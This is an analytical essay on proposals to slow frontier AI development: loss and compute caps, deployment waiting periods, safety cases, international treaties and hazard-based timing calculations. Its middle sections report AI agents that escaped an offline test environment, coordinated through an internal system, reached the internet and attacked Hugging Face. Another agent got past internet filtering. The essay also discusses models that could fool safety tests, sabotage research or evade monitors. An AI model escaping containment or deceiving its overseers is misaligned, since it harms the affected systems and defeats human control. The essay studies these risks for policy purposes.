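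Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised harder problems on 4 December. He likes loss as a research tool because labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

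Kaplan also thinks a lab could get round the limit with almost no downside, by changing its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite.

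A subtler version would be harder to catch. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the lab trains the model to give each of these tokens a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Each would have a loss of about 69, which adds 0.069 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would appear to have a loss of about 0.76, the same as that of the OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who could read the training code and data would probably notice the crudest tricks. They are less sure everyone would agree on what counts as a trick, since a lab may have honest reasons to change its training method.

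Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that labs could use the wait to find better ways to train.

A limit on training computation could also miss some advanced models. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times 10²⁶.

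Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what makes AI dangerous, but harder to measure. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing AI's share of research work, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

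Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite these problems. Pachocki himself admits that nobody knows how low the loss can go, or how a given loss relates to tests that a lab could act on. Larsen and colleagues reply that this uncertainty matters only to someone trying to choose the right moment to slow down, and they think that moment has already come. They worry more that today's pretrained models may be good enough for labs to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher through later training alone, in which case AI could cross the threshold without any lab breaking the limit.

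### The Hugging Face incident as a warning

The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei is the best test so far of whether people would recognise a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve the tests. The unreleased model did much of the damage. At least 1,200 agents took part, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*.

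There had been signs for two months. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave files on an internal OpenAI system. Other agents began using the system as a message board, and by late May some had found an indirect way onto the internet. On 4 July, their activity overloaded the system and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw, but the agents later found another. OpenAI learned that it was behind the Hugging Face attack only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

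This is strong evidence that a lab can see the signs of a problem and misread them as an ordinary fault, but weaker evidence that nobody could have recognised the problem. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so better monitoring of internal tests might have caught it in May. Krueger, who is sceptical of OpenAI's investigations, has asked whether the logs are complete enough to support the company's conclusions and whether anything could have tampered with them. He also notes that OpenAI seems to rely heavily on AI to investigate.

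The incident also counts against the idea that AI will go from harmless to uncontrollable without warning. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company called it a "warning shot" to the world. One of Grace's readers had said before the attack that minor warning shots were arriving constantly. The same reader thought people had misunderstood the claim that there would be none, which was meant as a rule for planning. It meant that humanity should be able to survive even without a warning, and that an AI cleverer than people would have good reason not to give one.

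OpenAI tightened security around its research, expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, put more effort into alignment during training and centralised its response to incidents. Cross reports that it also slowed its research. On 6 September, Pachocki said no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person.

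So the warning had effects, but no leading lab stopped. People who favor waiting can say this response was proportionate, since nobody was hurt. Krueger had already published *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) in March, four months before the attack. People who wait for a clear warning may discount each incident because it did little harm, until one does a great deal. A warning also helps only if people can still stop the next incident.

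### Whether the argument would have justified stopping earlier

If uncertainty about the threshold is enough to justify stopping, people should perhaps have stopped in 2016, when nobody knew where it was either. They would then have given up ten years of benefits, and safety researchers would have spent those years studying systems quite unlike today's.

One answer, which appears in Krueger's essay, is that people can sometimes make a fairly strong case that a system is safe because it lacks some crucial ability. A program trained only to play chess or Go is probably safe, however well it plays, and many of the leading systems of 2016 were like that. Krueger doesn't think the same defence works for a general system that is clearly very smart and that nobody fully understands. He gives the example of an AI that forgets everything after each conversation. It might seem unable to carry out a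 long plan, but it could pay people to give it a better memory, or trick them into doing so.

This answer doesn't cover March 2023, because GPT-4 was already a general system. By the same reasoning, people should have stopped then, as Yudkowsky urged at the time. AI has since improved for more than three and a half years without a catastrophe. Each safe year is some evidence that the risk that year was low, though someone who wanted to stop in 2023 can fairly reply that a driver who hasn't yet gone over the edge wasn't necessarily safe. Stopping then would also have meant giving up a lot.

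A better answer is that the chance of crossing soon is much higher now. In 2016, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 45 years away. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, then

(1 − *h*)⁴⁵ = 0.5, so *h* ≈ 1.5%.

Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or about 4.4% a year. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027 alone. The three estimates are for different milestones, so the comparison is crude, but the case for stopping is clearly stronger at 4% a year than at 1.5%, and much stronger at 50%.

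With this answer, the argument no longer justifies stopping at any date in history, but it now depends on forecasts, which it had seemed to avoid. Someone who agrees with Erdil that full automation is probably more than a decade away can accept that the threshold is hard to see and still think it is too early to stop. Larsen and colleagues want to slow down now not only because the threshold is hard to see, but also because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate for AI that is about to improve itself.

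### What would permit AI development to resume

Advocates of stopping disagree widely about when development could resume. Yudkowsky and Soares set the highest bar. They say it "might be feasible" to work close to the threshold if people understood exactly how intelligence works and exactly how AI's behaviour would change as it became more capable. Krueger isn't sure what researchers would need to find out, and thinks even solving alignment, as usually understood, might not be enough. Davidmanheim wants to stop all training until there are agreed rules, which governments and labs could in principle write within months or years.

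Pachocki's milestone falls between these. A new kind of monitor would be a definite achievement, but it might not prove that the next model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that we don't know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that we are unlikely to find a way soon.

A simple calculation shows why strong evidence is hard to get. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe, and that a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 5% of the time, then a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to 95%. But if a dangerous model can hide its intentions and passes half the time, the chance rises only to

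0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a model that can fool it once can probably fool it again. Researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reading of the model's goals from its internal workings.

People who think the chance of catastrophe is high still prefer a stop with no known end to continuing AI development. Others think the lack of a known end confirms Barnett's fear that a pause would become permanent. One of Grace's readers thought a pause had no political chance unless its supporters first agreed on the conditions for starting and ending it.

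## How quickly a slowdown could begin and how much time it would buy

Katja Grace's case for starting early depends on how long a slowdown takes to begin. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work since July, which gives some evidence of how long that takes. A company can stop a training run within days, but stopping one run barely delays dangerous AI. A delay of many years would probably need China's agreement.

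People also mean different things by a slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "pacing" has become popular although nobody knows how it would work, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first. The main proposals would stop different things, so they would buy different amounts of time.

### Delaying a training run

In November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He still opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

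Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the stored settings needed to run a copy. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer if it hasn't met its standards by January. It is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

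Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the setback. The estimate covers only the postponed run and leaves out any effect of moving staff from capability research to safety, which one commenter on StanislavKrym's post considered an important part of Anthropic's plan.

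The delay is so short because research continues. Anthropic can use its chips for experiments in the meantime, and apply what it learns to the run that starts in January. The model will arrive late, but it will probably be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

Researchers need ideas and the computing power to test them, and postponing one pretraining run takes away neither. Even a direct cut to one of them has a limited effect. In the Greenblatt model that Tadepalli uses, a lab that halves its experiment compute and keeps the same labour still progresses at 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its old speed. To halve its speed, it would have to give up about 79% of its experiment compute. If its total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it makes up for losing half in about nine months.

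### Making labs wait before they use a new model

A waiting period targets the loop in which each AI helps build the next. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and would let a government agency extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Safety researchers could study the new model during the wait, while capability researchers carried on with the old one.

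Lifland gives these median delays to a SAR, which would automate AI research, and to TED-AI, which would automate nearly all white-collar work:

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Both rows assume that the rule stays in force while AI is speeding up its own development. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a lab might make many small improvements and use each one immediately. Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain. They also come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, which had suggested that the research speed-up implied by METR's findings was very unlikely.

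The delay to TED-AI is roughly two waiting periods. Häggström's figure of 84 days is three times Lifland's four weeks because Häggström counts each wait as lost time, but researchers can keep making progress with the previous model.

A fixed wait becomes more effective as AI takes over the research. Suppose that AI does all of it, and that AI improves at a rate proportional to the ability of the newest model researchers may use. If its ability would grow at a continuous rate *k* without a waiting period, then with a wait of *w* it grows at a slower rate *g*, where

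*g* = *k* × e^(−*g* × *w*).

The table shows how long AI's ability takes to double in this simplified model, which is not the one Lifland used.

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.6 months |
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |

With the 75-day wait, a doubling that would otherwise take a year takes only 13% longer, but one that would otherwise take a month takes more than twice as long. A rule that seems almost pointless today could therefore matter a lot during very fast progress.

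Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a much longer wait, letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They add that older models would be less able to sabotage AI research or to align the next model with their own goals. This benefit doesn't depend on how much the wait delays progress.

### Capping computing power for AI research

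*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. The rest would go mainly to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast self-improvement, by a year.

Their example is a company that now uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. The cap would cut the computing power for that research to less than a quarter of its former level. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would fall to 52% of its old speed if people did all the research. If AI did all the research, the cap would also reduce the number of researchers, because they would run on chips. If that number fell in proportion to the chips, progress would fall to about 23% of its old speed. The cap would therefore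 slow progress more as AI replaced human researchers.

The 15% limit would also loosen as the company's total computing power grew. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute after about 19 months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions a stricter version that would fix the limit at 10% of the computing power spent on AI research at the end of 2026, or even at zero. A fixed limit wouldn't loosen as companies bought chips, although better algorithms would still let them do more with the same amount of compute.

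Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but say they might change their minds. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. Lifland and Dean would ideally use both.

Either rule needs someone to check what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs this check, since a company could secretly use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. An outside auditor would verify the totals.

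The sorting is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They think further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using the permitted 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allowed.

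### Blocking models that lack a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Where safety cases are required, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and must stop development if it can't. Progress slows only if the auditors aren't convinced, and the delay could then last anywhere from days to decades, depending on how long the company takes to answer their concerns.

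Westover thinks this would be the wrong way to slow AI now. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to approve models, and they might approve dangerous ones. Even if they judged every model correctly, thieves could still copy a company's methods and build something dangerous elsewhere.

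Westover also worries that auditors might block models for too long. That could happen, but it is hard to predict whether auditors would be too strict or too lenient without knowing who appoints them and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best system eventually, though it would take longer to prepare than their other proposals. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods. As an example, they suggest a maximum existential risk of 1% a month for each company. That sounds strict, but a company at the limit for a year would have a

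1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Several companies at the limit would make the total higher.

### The delays compared with the time people want

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay TED-AI by 15% to 42% of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would provide 4% to 8% if every leading lab adopted it. Capping research compute at 15% might provide about a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants.

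None of these would come close to the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary even if AI helps with the safety research. Larsen and Dean think their extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more lasting system.

The longer waiting period delays TED-AI by about 1.5 to 3 months more than it delays SAR. These extra months between the two milestones are worth more than earlier ones, because AI is then doing the research and safety researchers have the most advanced systems to study. In Carl Shulman's example, researchers at that stage have two months for work that needs six. The extra time would give them 3.5 to 5 months, which is still too little but about twice as much.

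Labs could also do more safety research without delaying AI, by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main version of the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Also cutting capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested.

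Larsen and Dean propose the opposite, giving many of the research chips to customers. Gan's proposal is easier to reconcile with a race, because a lab that adopted it would keep up with its rivals in research, though it would earn less. But Gan assumes that more computing power reliably produces useful safety research. If researchers mainly lack good ideas, or have to wait for new models to study, extra chips will reduce the risk much less than Gan calculates.

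### How quickly companies have stopped

OpenAI has halted some of its training twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of training for that long after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was also cautious because of early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

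The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers continued as usual. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run with more alignment measures rather than restart the one in which the incident occurred.

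OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Four weeks later, on 23 October, the company said training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). These are the dates of the announcements, so the pause itself may have been slightly shorter or longer than four weeks.

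A company that wants to stop can therefore do so within about five days of an incident. OpenAI took far longer to recognise the problem that led to the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring may have helped in September, and if it did, it saved far more time than a faster way to stop training could have.

Both pauses were short and gave OpenAI time to fix particular security faults. Nobody claims four weeks was enough to solve alignment. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, so a company might be less willing to stop for a problem that could take years to fix.

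Anthropic could begin its delay quickly for a different reason. It had not yet started the run, so it only had to leave the start date open. But Amodei had first called for slowing frontier AI development in September, more than two months before Anthropic announced this delay.

Governments have moved more slowly, even on voluntary measures. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, about three months after the signing. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January, about four months after the signing. Neither the auditors nor the standards would limit the speed of AI development, but a cap or a waiting period would need similar auditors.

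An emergency order might be quicker. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. For example, it could order them to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would then only have to check that no research was taking place, not decide which research was for safety. This blunt measure would be the easiest to start, but it would also stop safety research that needed chips. The government doesn't currently want to use it. Condon reports that in September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

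### Two plans for an international slowdown

"Plan A", the AI Futures Project's preferred plan in AI 2040, would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and companies in several countries would improve AI slowly over about a decade. The companies would share everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. This openness would also make a secret race harder, but it would give less careful developers access to the companies' methods.

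*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S", would go further. Its first article forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means. Members must also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent it in countries that haven't joined. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes no such duty. The draft explains that its rule is stricter because nuclear weapons already exist, whereas a single country that built superintelligence would defeat the treaty's whole purpose.

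Existing AI could stay in use, but some kinds would need international supervision. Only members could own chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. To verify this, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips were and what people were using them for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how well inspectors could check compliance by a rich country that was trying hard to cheat. No single method is enough, but several together could be effective. The inspectors' job would get harder if better algorithms let a cheat use fewer chips, or if new methods let it spread one training run over many sites. Their job would therefore be easier if governments agreed on a treaty soon.

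Past arms-control treaties took anything from months to more than a decade to come into force:

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

The test ban took about five years, counting the talks that began in 1958 and failed. Governments reached a deal in 1963 after leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections for them. Tests in the air were much easier to detect from abroad. New START built on rules and inspection methods that the two countries had already used for years. An AI treaty would have neither advantage, since AI research takes place indoors and there are no inspectors yet. If it still took only as long as New START and talks began in January 2027, it would come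 into force in October 2028. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably arrive before then.

Countries can pause an activity before they have a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated, and none tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Lifland proposes that the United States similarly pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

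A treaty can also end sooner than its members planned. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START had a 15-year term, but a member could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months is a short time to respond to a rival's decision to build superintelligence, so an AI treaty might need a longer notice period or a plan for what the other members will do if one leaves.

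### The American lead and antitrust law

The United States has only a short lead over China, which limits any slowdown it makes alone. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A one-year delay could use up the whole lead over China, and Anthropic's six weeks are a large part of a typical lead over an American rival.

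Westover thinks the American lead would last longer than it seems, because much Chinese progress comes from following American work. If half of it does, a halt in American progress would cut China's speed in half, and China would need 18 months instead of nine to close a nine-month gap. The one-half figure is only an illustration, and Chinese companies would probably invest more in their own research once there was less to copy.

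Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Chips matter more as AI takes over research, because a country with more of them can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If China had one unit of computing power and spent 64% of it on capability research, American companies limited to spending 15% of their nine units would still have 1.35 units for this research, about twice China's 0.64.

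That comparison treats American companies as one team. If five of them shared the chips equally, each would have 0.27 units for capability research, less than half of what a single Chinese project could use if it pooled the country's chips. Parrack discusses this possibility and the danger that export controls fail. The compute advantage makes a temporary American slowdown less risky than a lead of a few months suggests, but it would be safer if American companies could combine their efforts when China came close to catching up.

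Antitrust law may make it risky for AI companies to cooperate. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

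A company can delay its own training run without its rivals' consent, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown. A shared cap or waiting period would buy more time, but it raises a greater legal problem because competitors would have to agree to limit their research. Congress could make such an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company.

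## When to slow down if the date is unknown

Congress would have to decide on any such limit without knowing when AI will cross the risk threshold. Ord warns against using that uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient plausible date, like the mayor in the volcano example, or to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord expects it to last until the events are upon us, when there will be time only for crude emergency measures.

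Forecasts from the past year support Ord on this. METR's findings moved many of them earlier, but forecasters still disagree widely. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is likely in 2027. Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, now gives 2040 for "full automation". These are different events, but different definitions alone don't explain a 13-year gap.

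### Planning for early and late dates

Ord recommends hedging by giving early dates more effort than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared if AI became dangerous early. In the Forethought essay, Ord urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. But Ord suspects that some people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond insuring against an early date and are betting on one.

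The world would be very different if transformative AI arrived late. In 2028 the United States will probably still have the same president, and the same companies will probably lead the industry. By 2035 a crash might have ruined some of those companies, China might have built its own chip industry after 13 years of American export controls, and high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore wants people to rely less on plans that fit only today's conditions. For example, a slowdown that depended on the American lead in chips might be impossible by 2035.

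If dangerous AI arrives late, there is also time for slow projects. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give much of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. Training inspectors and working out how to verify a treaty are projects of this kind.

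### The cost of starting late

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. They use the earlier falling-hazard forecast, with a yearly hazard of 15% from 2027 through 2030 and 4% afterwards. Suppose the start-up lag, the time between deciding on a slowdown and its taking effect, is two years, slightly longer than New START took from the first talks to entry into force.

If governments start in January 2027, the slowdown takes effect in January 2029. The chance that AI has already crossed the threshold is

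1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%.

If they start three years later, it takes effect in January 2032, and the chance is

1 − 0.85⁴ × 0.96 ≈ 50%.

But the chance that the threshold lies beyond 2036 is

0.85⁴ × 0.96⁶ ≈ 41%.

In two-fifths of cases, the threshold falls in 2037 or later. Deciding in January 2027 to slow down would then be very early, at least ten years before the threshold, and the slowdown would begin at least eight years before it. In more than a quarter of cases, even a decision in January 2027 would be too late. The threshold falls between 2029 and 2036 in only 31% of cases.

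The table changes the lag and then the forecast. "Too late" means that AI crosses the threshold before the slowdown takes effect.

| Forecast | Start-up lag | Too late, starting January 2027 | Too late, starting January 2030 | Threshold after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% a year to 2030, then 4% | 2 years | 28% | 50% | 41% |
| 15% a year to 2030, then 4% | 3 months | 4% | 41% | 41% |
| 15% a year to 2030, then 4% | 5 years | 50% | 56% | 41% |
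| Certain to fall in 2030–2033, each year equally likely | 2 years | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Certain to fall in 2027–2030, each year equally likely | 2 years | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The 2030–2033 forecast and the wide forecast have almost the same median, around the end of 2031. Someone who believed the 2030–2033 forecast could wait until January 2028 to start without risking being late. Waiting that long is risky under the wide forecast, which puts a lot of probability on the next two years. So two people who agree on the median can reasonably disagree about whether to start now.

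Only the date when the slowdown takes effect matters here, so a five-year lag does as much harm as deciding three years late with a two-year lag. Cutting a year from the lag helps as much as deciding a year sooner.

The hazard, or yearly chance of reaching the threshold, matters most over the next few years. If a slowdown takes two years to take effect, the chance that it comes too late is 9% at Ord's rate of about 4.4% a year, 28% at 15% and 75% at 50%. The lag matters almost as much, and governments have more control over it. The hazard after 2030 doesn't affect whether a slowdown started now would come too late, but it does affect the chance that the threshold comes after 2036, which would be 49% if the later hazard were 1% instead of 4%, and 28% if it were 10%. Evidence about whether AI progress will stall therefore mainly helps to estimate how much would be lost by acting too early.

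### Waiting for a warning sign

Many people who would wait to slow down AI development plan to act once there is a warning. For example, *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever one leading developer's tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities, all the leading developers pause certain work until they have analysed the danger and taken precautions.

A warning helps only if enough time remains to act on it. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on predicting abrupt shifts in complex systems, separates the delay in deciding from the delay in acting. If the warning comes δ years ahead, it is useful when

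δ > decision delay + action delay.

With a total lag of two years, a warning that comes one year before the threshold is useless, however reliable it is.

If the warning comes at least two years ahead with probability *q*, and otherwise not at all, waiting never gets a slowdown in place in time more often than acting at once. In the illustration, the threshold has a 72% chance of lying beyond January 2029. Acting at once would be in time in all of those cases, and waiting would be in time in a share *q* of them. Waiting can be better only because acting at once does more harm, through delayed benefits, a smaller lead or lost public support.

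Let *D* be the harm that a timely slowdown would prevent, and *C* the extra cost of starting now instead of at the warning. Waiting is better when

0.72 × (1 − *q*) × *D* < *C*.

| Extra cost of starting now, as a share of the harm prevented | Waiting is better if the chance of a usable warning is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 31% |

Even if the catastrophe is extinction, *C* may not be tiny compared with *D*, because *D* depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. If it would cut the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, *D* is a hundredth of the catastrophe's harm, and the harm from a long delay to new medicines could be a large share of that. Yudkowsky and Barnett would put very different numbers in this table even if they agreed about *q*.

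The calculation leaves out false alarms. If a false alarm has a 10% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 65%. A government that responded to every alarm would probably slow down too early anyway, and one that learned to ignore them might ignore the real one. People can also misunderstand a sign they have seen, as OpenAI did when it misread its agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack.

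A publicly known rule could also change how labs behave before any warning comes. *From trends to optimized forecasts* notes that expecting an abrupt shift can have effects long before the shift happens, for example in financial systems. A lab that expected a worrying test result to trigger a pause might hurry to finish its training run, or avoid running the test.

### Whether an early pause is wasted

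On the simplest assumption, that all progress stops during a pause and then resumes at its old rate, a three-year pause delays every later ability by three years. A threshold that AI would have crossed in 2040 moves to 2043, whether the pause begins in 2029 or 2036. A pause long before the threshold is therefore useful, despite the common objection that it achieves nothing, and it is more likely than a later pause to begin before AI crosses the threshold.

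The objection to pausing early therefore needs another reason. One is the overhang, because an early pause gives labs more years to catch up. So a pause that bans only large training runs is the kind most likely to be wasted if it comes early.

Labs wouldn't have to spend the extra chips on catching up, though. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab whose computing power quadruples each year and that normally uses half of it for capability research. If the lab starts a year late, it can follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power and put much of the rest into safety research. A lab in a race would instead use the extra chips to go faster, so there is good reason to limit the share of chips that labs use for capability research after a pause.

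The other reason is that safety researchers may learn less from early models. Gan's model covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between an Automated Coder and TED-AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each month of ordinary safety research makes every later model about 8% less dangerous. The value of pausing for a month is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of the 18 months, this is

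0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117,

which is enough to lower the 75% to about 72%. As the lab advances, *A* shrinks and *w* grows. After about 16 months the value becomes negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Gan then varies when a one-year pause begins within this period. During the pause, the computing power of the lab's capability researchers goes to safety work. Pausing at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later date does better. Waiting clearly lowers the risk only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also lose their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

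Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which often recommends hurrying to AGI and pausing there. Much of his disagreement with Gan comes from different assumptions about safety research. In the Bostrom scenarios described earlier, risk falls more than 20 times as fast just after AGI arrives as it did before. Gan tests only a threefold improvement. Nobody has measured the improvement for real systems, and its size could decide which of them is right.

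Gan also considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6% per company and to delay no milestone by more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes in the model, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises.

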